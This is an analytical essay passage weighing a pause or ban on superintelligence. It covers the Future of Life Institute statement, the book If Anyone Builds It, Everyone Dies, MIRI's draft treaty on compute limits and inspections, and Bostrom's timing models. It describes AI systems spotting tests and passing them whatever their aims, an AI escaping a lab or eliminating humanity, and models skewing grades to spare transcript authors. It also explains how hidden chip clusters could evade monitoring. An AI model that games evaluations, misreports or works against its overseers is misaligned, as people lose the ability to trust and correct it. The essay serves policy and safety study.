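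Marc Andreessen, an investor who had co-written the first popular web browser, put the point more harshly. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, of October 2023, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that allowing deaths which AI could have prevented was "a form of murder". He listed "existential risk" among the slogans of what he described as a sixty-year campaign to demoralise people about technology. The manifesto doesn't estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. He had addressed that risk in June, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error, because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and has no wants. If he is right, there is no such risk to weigh against the lives AI could save. But a chess program has no wants in his sense and still beats people who are trying to stop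 it, so a lack of wants doesn't settle whether a system could work against its owners.

Andreessen also charged in his June essay that some supporters of AI regulation were companies hoping for rules that would keep out competitors. Hardly anyone had accused Joy of such a motive. The charge may be true of some companies, but it does not explain well a demand to stop all the leading companies at once. Andreessen's own firm also had large investments in AI.

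In the podcast interview *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Dwarkesh Patel raised the concern that a moratorium might look like crying wolf, because the systems of 2023 were not yet dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that neither he nor the people behind the letter had claimed they were. His reply answers the charge of exaggeration, but people who see nothing bad happen may still not listen the next time. Waiting also has a drawback, because more companies and customers depend on the technology each year.

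The most developed reply came in September from Nora Belrose, who studied the inner workings of language models at the research group EleutherAI. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, she argued that a pause would increase the risk of catastrophe in three ways. It would push research underground and into countries with looser rules, the objection Kurzweil raised in 2000. It would limit safety researchers, who learn mainly by testing ideas on working systems, to models no stronger than GPT-4. And it would make progress less gradual, because chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause, allowing developers to make a sudden jump when it ended.

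The point about safety research was new. Joy's critics had argued that defenders need the latest knowledge, but in 2000 there were no systems to experiment on. MIRI's history is good evidence for the point, since its researchers spent years on theory with little to test it on and ended with almost no results. But the argument supports a halt at a later stage, when models are informative and not yet dangerous, better than it supports no halt. There is no agreed way to recognise that stage. Grace had also heard the argument about safety research, and thought it could support either side.

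The concern about a sudden jump resembles Yudkowsky's 2001 argument that delay is dangerous because computers keep improving. How much the jump matters depends on the length of the pause. If the same money buys twice as much computing every two years, a six-month pause would let developers train with only about 1.2 times as much computing. After ten years they could use 32 times as much, not counting better algorithms. By outside estimates, OpenAI used roughly 70 times as much computing to train GPT-4 as GPT-3.

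So the argument is weak against the letter's six-month pause, but much stronger against a long pause that lets chip development and research continue. Yudkowsky's plan to shut down large computing clusters and keep lowering the limit on training compute would prevent the jump for as long as it lasted. But Belrose expected any realistic pause to fall well short of covering the whole world, and Yudkowsky was willing to use airstrikes to enforce a worldwide ban.

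## The case for prohibiting superintelligence, 2025

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, published the much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

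Kurzweil had objected that the criterion in the 2023 letter, "more powerful than GPT-4", was too vague. The new appeal refers to an ability instead of a particular model, but people still have to agree on what that ability is. The preamble describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; web copy dated March 2026), defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. A system that outperformed everyone at most tasks but was very poor at a few would be superintelligent under the announcement's definition but not under the preamble's. An inspector could not use either definition to recognise a superintelligent system before it was trained.

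Stuart Russell, who signed, said this was not a ban in the usual sense but a requirement for adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the condition of scientific consensus, which resembles what governments require of the makers of new drugs. The condition of public buy-in is different, because even if every scientist thought a machine safe, building it would still be illegal until the public agreed. The signatories did not say who would judge whether the scientific consensus was broad enough, or which country's public had to agree.

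Bengio and Wozniak were again among the signatories, joined by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Meghan. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed, as did some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* describes the choice of Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck as an attempt to appeal to Trump's movement while Trump's staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

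About 65,000 people had signed by the end of the month, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. By late July 2026 the count was 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. That is more than twice the number who signed the 2023 letter, but nearly all of them signed in the first ten days.

The institute also sponsored and released a poll of 2,000 American adults. Hardin reports that only 5 percent supported the existing unregulated development, 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. That last position is hard to disagree with, since few people would want a machine built before anyone thinks it safe. The result does not show how many would still support a ban if it meant giving up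 new medicines or letting another country go first. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, overstated the results when he said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, because that 95 percent includes people with no opinion and people who want the race to continue under rules. The poll is better evidence that the developers lacked strong public buy-in, which was one of the two conditions.

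### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

A month before the statement, Yudkowsky and Soares had published their case for a ban in a short book for general readers. Their claim is that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die, as *IABIED Book Review* quotes it. The argument has roughly five premises:

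1. Engineers grow modern AI systems more than they design them. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* compares training to giving a plant water, soil and sunlight without knowing much about its DNA. Nobody can work out from the billions of numbers inside a system how it will behave.
2. A system that outperforms people at nearly everything will act as though it wants things, and will pursue them.
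3. What it wants will almost certainly differ from what its developers tried to train into it. Evolution selected our ancestors for having children, and once people were clever enough they invented contraception.
4. A superintelligence with such preferences would have a reason to get rid of people, either to stop them from building a rival or because it had another use for what they live on, and it would succeed.
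5. Nobody would be left to learn from the mistake and try again.

Critics have attacked the third premise most. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it the crux of the book and complains that Yudkowsky and Soares support it with a few vague examples and then restate it. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, objects that the premise proves too much. If any drift from our present values ruins the future, our descendants will ruin it too, because their culture will differ from ours. This is a good reply to the book's gloomy view of a universe run by AIs, but it doesn't answer the claim that the AIs would kill us, which our descendants have no particular reason to do.

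The comparison with evolution shows that a process which selects for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. Unlike evolution, though, AI development lets people test and retrain a model many times before they release it. But their tests only measure behaviour, and a system clever enough to recognise a test could pass it whatever it wanted. A mismatch between what developers train for and what a system wants therefore seems likely enough to worry about, but the comparison does not support the stronger premise in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that a match is "vanishingly unlikely".

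Other reviewers objected to different parts of the argument. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* holds that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things, though the reviewer later added some evidence that this may be starting. When Anthropic asked models to grade transcripts, they gave positive grades about 74 percent of the time if told that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, but only 3 percent of the time if told that a positive grade would. This supports the premise that AI systems act on preferences. It is weaker support for the premise that those preferences are alien, because reluctance to get somebody punished is a human motive, even if it made the models bad at grading.

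Transformer's *Book Review* asks why a superior AI would exterminate us, when humans haven't exterminated monkeys even though doing so might suit our aims better. The comparison offers little reassurance, since more than half of all primate species are threatened with extinction, mostly because people want the land for something else. Lawfare finds that the book leaves three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The last question matters because weaker systems might fail in ways that people survive and learn from, which would give them more than one try.

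In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied for Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They complained that predictions of doom can't be falsified. That is a fair objection to the premise that a superintelligence would win, which nobody can test safely, but the grading experiment shows that people can test at least some claims about the goals of trained models.

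Collier's *More Was Possible* also finds that the book only partly explains some of its premises. The case for a ban can survive much of this criticism. Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about a 33 percent chance. At 60 percent each, the conclusion still has about an 8 percent chance. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* calls the first two parts the best general account of the risk, but finds the thesis unpersuasive and objects to the recommendations in the last part. A reader can accept much of the argument without supporting a ban, because the case for a ban also depends on whether it could work.

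### How a ban would work

Four members of MIRI's technical governance team tried to show that a halt could work by drafting a treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt, so their case does not rely on the near-certainty of doom in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

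Their draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, and nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They therefore limit the number of calculations that go into training, which inspectors can count:

| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² calculations | No approval needed |
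| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers report the code and data beforehand, use only approved methods, and need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
| More than 10²³ of further training for a model that already exists | Banned |

Scher and colleagues describe the ceiling of 10²⁴ calculations as slightly below what developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. That is reasonable for the cheaper Chinese models, such as DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10²⁴. But the ceiling is only about three times what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, and about a twentieth of the 2 × 10²⁵ that outsiders estimate it used for GPT-4. President Biden's 2023 order only required companies to report training runs, and its threshold was a hundred times higher than the treaty's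 ceiling. The drafters chose a low figure because methods improve and because they think a ceiling that is too high would be far worse than one that is too low.

The limits on calculations depend on controlling the chips. The draft measures computing capacity in units of Nvidia's H100, a chip that companies use to train AI. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days after the treaty came into force to find and consolidate these clusters and hand over a register of their locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

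Owners could keep their chips and keep running existing models on them. Inspectors would look for secret training by stationing people and cameras on site, measuring power use, and rerunning some of the declared work to see whether it matched. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. They would monitor the factories that make new chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them.

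The 16-chip limit fits the limits on calculations. At the speed the drafters assume (half the chip's peak rate in a low-precision format), 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² calculations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A small undeclared cluster could therefore reach the monitored range but hardly the banned one.

A somewhat larger hidden cluster is a harder problem. The drafters think a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. By the same arithmetic, 1,000 hidden chips could finish a banned run of 10²⁴ operations in under 12 days, and 100 could do it in about four months. Matching GPT-4 would take 1,000 chips roughly eight months. With the methods of 2025, a cheat who could stay hidden would still be well behind that year's leading companies.

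If a government suspected cheating, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The draft bases this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The draft instead requires the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are only the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. It keeps the kind of veto that Baruch had wanted to remove, perhaps because neither country would sign without it, and relies on each government's intelligence services to detect cheating by the other.

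### Chips instead of knowledge

Joy had expected that restricting knowledge would be the only way to control the new technologies. But advanced AI turned out to need thousands of specialised chips, which makes it more like the atomic bomb than an engineered plague, and Scher and colleagues take many of their precedents from nuclear arms control.

The advocates of a ban also want people to give up much less than Joy seemed to. He worried about three fields, while they would give up only superintelligence and keep the medical, scientific and industrial uses of AI. Their aim resembles Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment, but they apply it to AI, the one field where he could not name anything to relinquish. In practice the ban would be broader, because nobody knows how far a developer can go before the danger starts. The draft therefore bans activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence,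 and the drafters admit that the limits on research may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

Joy wrote nothing about when people might resume work on a forbidden technology. The treaty has unlimited duration, and its drafters think the halt might last decades. They suggest lifting it once researchers have a record, over several years, of solving alignment problems, experts agree that the methods work, there are strong controls on misuse, and a cautious project under worldwide monitoring can do the work. These suggestions detail the statement's condition of scientific consensus but leave out public buy-in. Under the draft, the Executive Council decides, and the public has no formal role.

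### When a given ability needs fewer chips

A rule based on the number of calculations weakens as programmers learn to get the same ability from fewer of them. Scher and colleagues raise this objection, using a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that the number needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run that takes 10²⁵ calculations would need about 4 × 10²² five years later. The 16 chips that anyone may keep undeclared could do that many in a month.

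The threefold figure is rounded and uncertain. Ho's team found that the requirement halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year, with a range of 5 to 14 months. In five years, a run of 10²⁵ would shrink to about 5 × 10²³ at the slow end of that range and about 2 × 10²¹ at the fast end. Both are below the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴, so the objection holds across the range and the rate affects only the timing. The data also end in 2023, before companies began to get large gains from training models to reason step by step, so the present rate may well be faster. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the requirement 7.2-fold by itself, equal to about two years of progress at the average rate.

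The treaty's technical body could respond by lowering the limits. To keep the same abilities out of reach at a threefold rate, it would have to cut the ceiling to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, less than half the original draft's threshold for monitoring. The limit on undeclared chips would fall from 16 H100s to about a fifteenth of one, less computing power than one expensive gaming card from 2022. Inspectors would then be looking into private homes, as Postrel had said Joy's plan would require. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

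The other response is to stop people from finding better methods, which returns to Joy's idea of forbidden knowledge. The draft would restrict research on more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Countries would have to prevent the most dangerous part of this work, and could not fund, teach or publish it. The drafters call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" and accept them only because limits on chips would otherwise lose their effect.

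They offer some precedents. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

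This part of the ban is harder to enforce because many people have relevant knowledge. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions, perhaps tens of millions, have basic technical knowledge. The leading AI companies would be easier to monitor. Scher and colleagues put their technical staff at around 5,000 and think that the people critical to the most advanced work number in the hundreds. Governments could interview them, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organisations whose work comes close to what is banned. But the drafters admit that a few researchers using ordinary computers and a quite different approach to AI might escape notice. Controls on chips would therefore only postpone the danger Joy saw in a lone person with the right knowledge.

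The restrictions might postpone superintelligence for a long time. Even an imperfect ban on research helps by slowing the fall in the amount of computing required. As an illustration, if a superintelligence would take 10²⁸ calculations with present methods and that requirement kept falling threefold a year, a developer could build one within the ceiling after a little over eight years. If restrictions reduced the rate to 1.3-fold, it would take about 35 years. The chip limits should help to slow research too, because testing a new training method properly usually takes a lot of computing. However, nobody knows the real figure for superintelligence. If it is only 10²⁵, the ceiling might fail within about two years at the threefold rate and nine at the slower one.

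Some people would prefer to stop later, when the danger is clearer. The drafters answer that methods already public will stay public, and that more chips reach more places every year. They add that once somebody has trained a model that can do AI research itself, limiting the training of new models will not be enough, and inspectors will also have to check what people use existing models for. In August 2025 they thought that existing models did not obviously have this ability. The whole design depends on this assumption, which has become weaker with each stronger model released since.

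### Rivalry, defection and the power of the enforcer

Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House say that the Future of Life Institute's campaigns would slow innovation and cede ground to China, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. Drexler and More had made a similar argument about restraint by responsible countries. Scher and colleagues accept most of this argument. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped without enforcement elsewhere, the halt might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. They conclude that the agreement has to include China from the start and then cover everyone, and they admit that the United States would lose its lead as a result.

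This answers the objection that a ban means surrender, but it leaves open whether the American and Chinese governments would both want one. In Grace's model of an arms race, holding back is the better choice only for a player who thinks the danger is high enough and expects the other to hold back too. The drafters thought neither government was worried enough in mid-2025. The drafters expect the political will to appear once leaders understand the risk, but a lack of understanding may not be the obstacle. A leader who put the chance of extinction at 2 percent and the chance of a decisive advantage much higher could understand the argument and still refuse a ban.

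They suggest starting with easier steps, such as a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI in attacks on power grids or hospitals. Advance notice of large training runs would come next, then binding limits. Arms control between hostile countries has usually developed this way. But the process is slow, and the drafters warn that the plan may stop working if governments delay. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) responded for the institute to the UN debate that September. He welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

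Countries might also sign and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with the 1972 convention on biological weapons. The advocates reply that an AI treaty would have inspectors, a register and a physical object to count, all of which that convention lacked. They would also protect whistleblowers, as Joy had wanted, by offering them and their families asylum and voiding any contract that forbids them to speak. These protections might do little for someone inside a military project in a country that punishes disloyalty, because asylum only helps people who can get out.

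A government can also leave a treaty legally. Under the draft, it would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. A small country might be forced to do this, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China agreeing to it after deciding that its supreme interests required it to leave. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, including switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips. These switches would have to be safe from hackers, and either government could easily use them to cripple the other's economy in an unrelated dispute.

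When sanctions and other pressure fail, the draft allows any member to sabotage or seize chips, or destroy them by military action, and obliges other members not to retaliate. This is Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal with some legal limits. An attacker must publish its reasons, may not take territory or change a government, and must stop once the threat has ended. The drafters cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. If the target were a nuclear power, its promise not to retaliate would depend on whether it believed, at that moment, that the strike was justified.

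Many people who accept that a ban could work still fear whoever would enforce it. The treaty's officials would know where all the large computing clusters were, decide which methods researchers could use and track scientists' careers. Advocates reply that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They add that governments already monitor nuclear plants, restrict exports and classify research, and that narrow powers and transparency could limit abuse.

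The comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it. It does less to justify the government that the draft would set up. The Executive Council can amend the treaty by consensus, and its amendments bind every member, while other countries may only make recommendations. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve every training run large enough to be worth monitoring, anywhere in the world. The Council also reviews whether a military strike was justified, but because it decides by consensus, a member could block any finding against its own strike. The "credible evidence" that the draft requires for a strike would come largely from intelligence services, which were wrong about Iraq's biological weapons in 2003.

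These are faults in one draft, and its writers expect negotiators to change it. Adding members to the Council and excluding the accused country from the vote would fix some of them. But each change would make the treaty less attractive to the two governments that have to sign it first.

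## What waiting would cost

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted might halt work on superintelligence for decades, and about 170,000 people die every day. If a superintelligence could have saved many of them, the halt would lead to deaths too. Max More had this in mind when he called ageing a serial extinction, but neither he nor Andreessen worked out how much risk saving those lives would justify.

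### A simple calculation

Suppose that superintelligence would end ageing, and that only people now alive count. About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year. At that rate, about 14 percent of the people alive at the start of a 20-year ban would die before it ended.

If a company launched a superintelligence today with a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, each person would have on average an 80 percent chance of living to see the end of ageing. After a 20-year ban, 86 percent of people would still be alive, but they would then face the risk of the later launch. To give people the same 80 percent chance, the ban would have to reduce that risk to about 7 percent, a cut of about two thirds. If the risk today is only 10 percent, launching now gives a 90 percent chance, so the ban would lower people's chances even if it removed all the risk.

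| Risk if launched now | Risk at which a 10-year ban breaks even | Risk at which a 20-year ban breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | No cut is enough |
| 20% | 14% | 7% |
| 50% | 46% | 42% |
| 80% | 78% | 77% |

The higher the starting risk, the less a ban has to reduce it to be worthwhile. Someone who puts the risk from superintelligence at 95 percent, as Yudkowsky roughly does, should accept a 20-year ban that lowers it to 94 percent. So people who disagree about how much would be lost by waiting mostly disagree about the risk.

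The example leaves out four things, all of which favour the ban:

- People who die during the ban still live some of those years, while a catastrophe at the start would take all of them.
- Weaker AI could save lives in the meantime.
- Superintelligence might not end ageing, in which case waiting would cost far fewer lives.
- It ignores everyone not yet born, which turns out to matter most.

### Bostrom's model

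In early 2026, Bostrom worked through the same trade-off in much more detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He took a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. He answered the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by saying that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. Critics of AI had compared building it to Russian roulette, but he thought a better comparison was a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation.

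His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have on average about 40 years left. He supposes that with it, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives an average of 1,400 years. Launching then raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that everyone dies. This holds for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

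The result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If a successful superintelligence had only a 1 percent chance of extending life this far, and otherwise left lifespans unchanged, the average would rise from 40 years to about 54. The model would still justify a 25 percent risk of killing everyone. Max More's charge that Joy reasoned like Pascal applies at least as well to this calculation.

Hardly anyone proposes waiting forever, so Bostrom's second model is more useful. It lets safety research reduce the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as the lives it saves by making the launch safer outnumber the lives lost to ordinary causes. With *p* as the starting risk, *r* as the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ as the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best wait is

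*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or no wait at all if the part in square brackets is 1 or less. He then made the model more realistic by valuing later years less than earlier ones, making life after the launch twice as good, and assuming that people dislike gambling with their lives. The table gives his best waits if research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it.

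| Model | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years discounted by 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Dislike of gambling | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

In the last row, the risk remaining at launch is between 18 and 21 percent for the three higher starting risks. In those cases, the best available outcome in the model carries a roughly one in five chance of killing everyone. Waiting longer is not worthwhile if research progresses very quickly, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slowly, because waiting gains little.

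The short waits depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom used 2.5 percent a year, or one divided by 40 years. That gives the right average lifespan but too many early deaths, since most people now alive are young and will die decades from now. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. At that rate, his formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of eight months, and about 20 years instead of 9.4. The true figures are a little lower, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. But even at 1 percent a year, the eight-month wait becomes nearly nine years. With a realistic death rate, his basic model supports a pause of about a decade for someone who puts the risk at 20 percent.

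### Fast at first, then a pause

Bostrom advises building AGI quickly and pausing before launch, because he expects researchers to make AI safer much faster once they have a working AGI to study. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His scenarios assume that the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months after AGI arrives, then at 25 percent a year for another year, and more slowly after that. This cuts the risk by almost half in the first 16 months. In one scenario, AGI would normally take five years, the starting risk is 20 percent and developers can go as fast as they like. The best plan is then to build AGI at once and launch it 16 months later.

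Nora Belrose had made a similar point about safety research in 2023. But Bostrom chose the rates himself to illustrate the argument, and nobody has measured them. The model also counts the danger of AI only at launch, leaving out the risk that an AGI still being studied in a laboratory could escape or be stolen. If that risk is large, hurrying to reach AGI looks much worse.

Bostrom also listed ways a pause could go wrong. An exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories. A temporary pause might become permanent, because whoever has to approve the launch can always find a reason to say "not today". He thought it more attractive for a leading developer to use its own lead for extra precautions, since that kind of pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he put any current lead at a few months. He did not recommend a policy based on the models alone.

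Waiting would also harm some people more than others. The old and the sick are the most likely to die during a ban, and the very poor have less to lose from a risky launch, so Bostrom argued that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch. He answered the possible objection that people over 70 have already had a full life with a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their remaining time, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to extend it. Bostrom granted that many would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but thought that young people's concern for their parents roughly cancels this out.

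### Objections to counting only the living

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, where readers criticised it at length. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the calculation leaves out most of what people want, including happy lives for their children and the world's survival. He also expected people to quote the surgery comparison without its qualifications. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality.

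Bostrom answered that he did not think the person-affecting view was the whole truth, and that philosophers often work out the implications of one position at a time. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future ones. That is true, but a government that spends little on people in the year 2500 may still care a lot whether there are any. Habryka was also right that some of the paper's conclusions leave out the condition they depend on. For example, the claim that surgery is the right comparison holds only for someone who accepts the person-affecting view.

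In *Full speed ahead!*, the statistician Olle Haggstrom made a similar complaint. He thought that if you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, most would refuse even 1 percent. He cited no survey, and the evidence is mixed. A commenter on LessWrong pointed to research by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked directly, did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad. Neither his claim nor this research shows what people would choose for themselves if they believed the offer of a very long life was real.

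The most useful criticism came from a reader who reran the basic model. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, a purely selfish person does best to wait eight months, with a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. Someone willing to give up a tenth of that for future generations would wait 11 years and still have a life expectancy of 1,008 years. The risk at launch would then be about 6 percent, compared with about 19 percent after eight months. Someone willing to give up half would wait at least 28 years in every case the reader covered. So Bostrom's advice to hurry depends on giving future people almost no weight.

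### When future generations count

Bostrom was himself the best-known writer on the opposite view. More than twenty years earlier, in *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live if humanity spread to other stars. He assumed that our local supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10¹⁰ people. On those figures, every second of delay loses more than 10¹³ potential lives.

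He nonetheless concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction loses everything. By his estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If the stars remain usable for a billion years, 1 percent of that time is 10 million years.

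This reverses the answer in the worked example. A 20-year ban uses up 0.000002 percent of a billion years, and cutting the risk from 20 percent to 19 would gain about 500,000 times as much as the ban loses. A ban is also worthwhile when the risk starts at 10 percent, where previously no reduction was large enough to justify one. The calculation still counts the deaths during the ban in full, but they hardly affect the total because so many future lives are at stake.

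The 2003 article also says that a person-affecting utilitarian would have to weigh speed against safety, so Bostrom's 2026 paper develops an idea he already had and does not retract the article. People who reject the conclusion of *Astronomical Waste* mostly reject its assumption that it is a loss if a happy person never comes into existence. But the reader's calculation with a tenth of life expectancy showed that someone can favour waiting without fully accepting that assumption.

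Even if future generations count fully, waiting has dangers of its own. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) pointed out that a superintelligence could reduce other risks, such as engineered diseases, so delaying it leaves people exposed to them for longer. Suppose those risks come to 0.1 percent a year and a superintelligence would remove them. To be worthwhile, a 20-year ban would then have to cut the risk from AI by about two percentage points, which is far more than 0.000002 but much less than the 13 points needed when only the living count. Binder (2021) used a model of this kind in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He found that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

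The argument also supports a long ban but not an endless one. In 2003 Bostrom counted anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe. If spreading to the stars requires superintelligence, a ban that nobody ever lifted would be such a catastrophe. On this view, the conditions for ending a ban matter far more than whether it lasts 20 years or 50.

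### Whether narrower AI would be enough

Advocates of a ban reply that people do not have to choose between superintelligence and ordinary medicine, because they want to keep the medical uses of AI. If narrower systems could deliver most of the medical benefit, a ban would do much less harm. If they halved the death rate, for example, about 7 percent of people would die during a 20-year ban instead of 14 percent. To offset those deaths, the ban would only have to cut a 20 percent risk from superintelligence to about 14 percent.

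Research published in 2025 gives this some support. In June, Insilico Medicine reported in *Nature Medicine* on a trial of a drug for a fatal scarring disease of the lungs. The company had used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. In August, MIT researchers described antibiotics they had designed with generative AI, which worked against drug-resistant infections in mice.

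But the lung trial had only 71 patients, and in May 2025 Recursion, another company that uses AI to find drugs, dropped its most advanced candidate after longer-term results did not confirm promising early ones. By the end of that year no regulator had approved a drug discovered by AI. And each of these drugs treats a single disease. Demographers have estimated that curing all cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy, because people who avoided it would soon die of something else. Narrower AI could therefore deliver most of the medical progress people expect but very little of the 1,400 years in Bostrom's model, which depend on ending ageing.

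The line between narrow and general AI is also hard to draw. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, took just over 10²⁴ calculations to train, so it would have needed an exemption under the draft treaty. Google's "AI co-scientist" of February 2025, which suggested existing drugs that then worked against leukaemia cells in the laboratory, runs on a general language model, and the draft would stop developers from training much better ones. A strict ban would therefore slow some of the medical research that its advocates rely on to limit the harm from waiting.

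Bostrom accepted that effective anti-ageing treatment, from weaker AI or from ordinary research, could push back the best launch date considerably. If people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, he wrote, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. Another reader complained that he had treated this possibility as a side case and given it no probability. Bostrom's reason was that weaker AI is unlikely to reduce deaths quickly, because new medicines need long trials and then years to reach most of the world. This argument is good when applied to a pause of a year or two but much weaker for a 20-year ban, because drugs designed in the first few years of the ban would have time to reach patients.

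## Bills, ordinances and pledges in 2026

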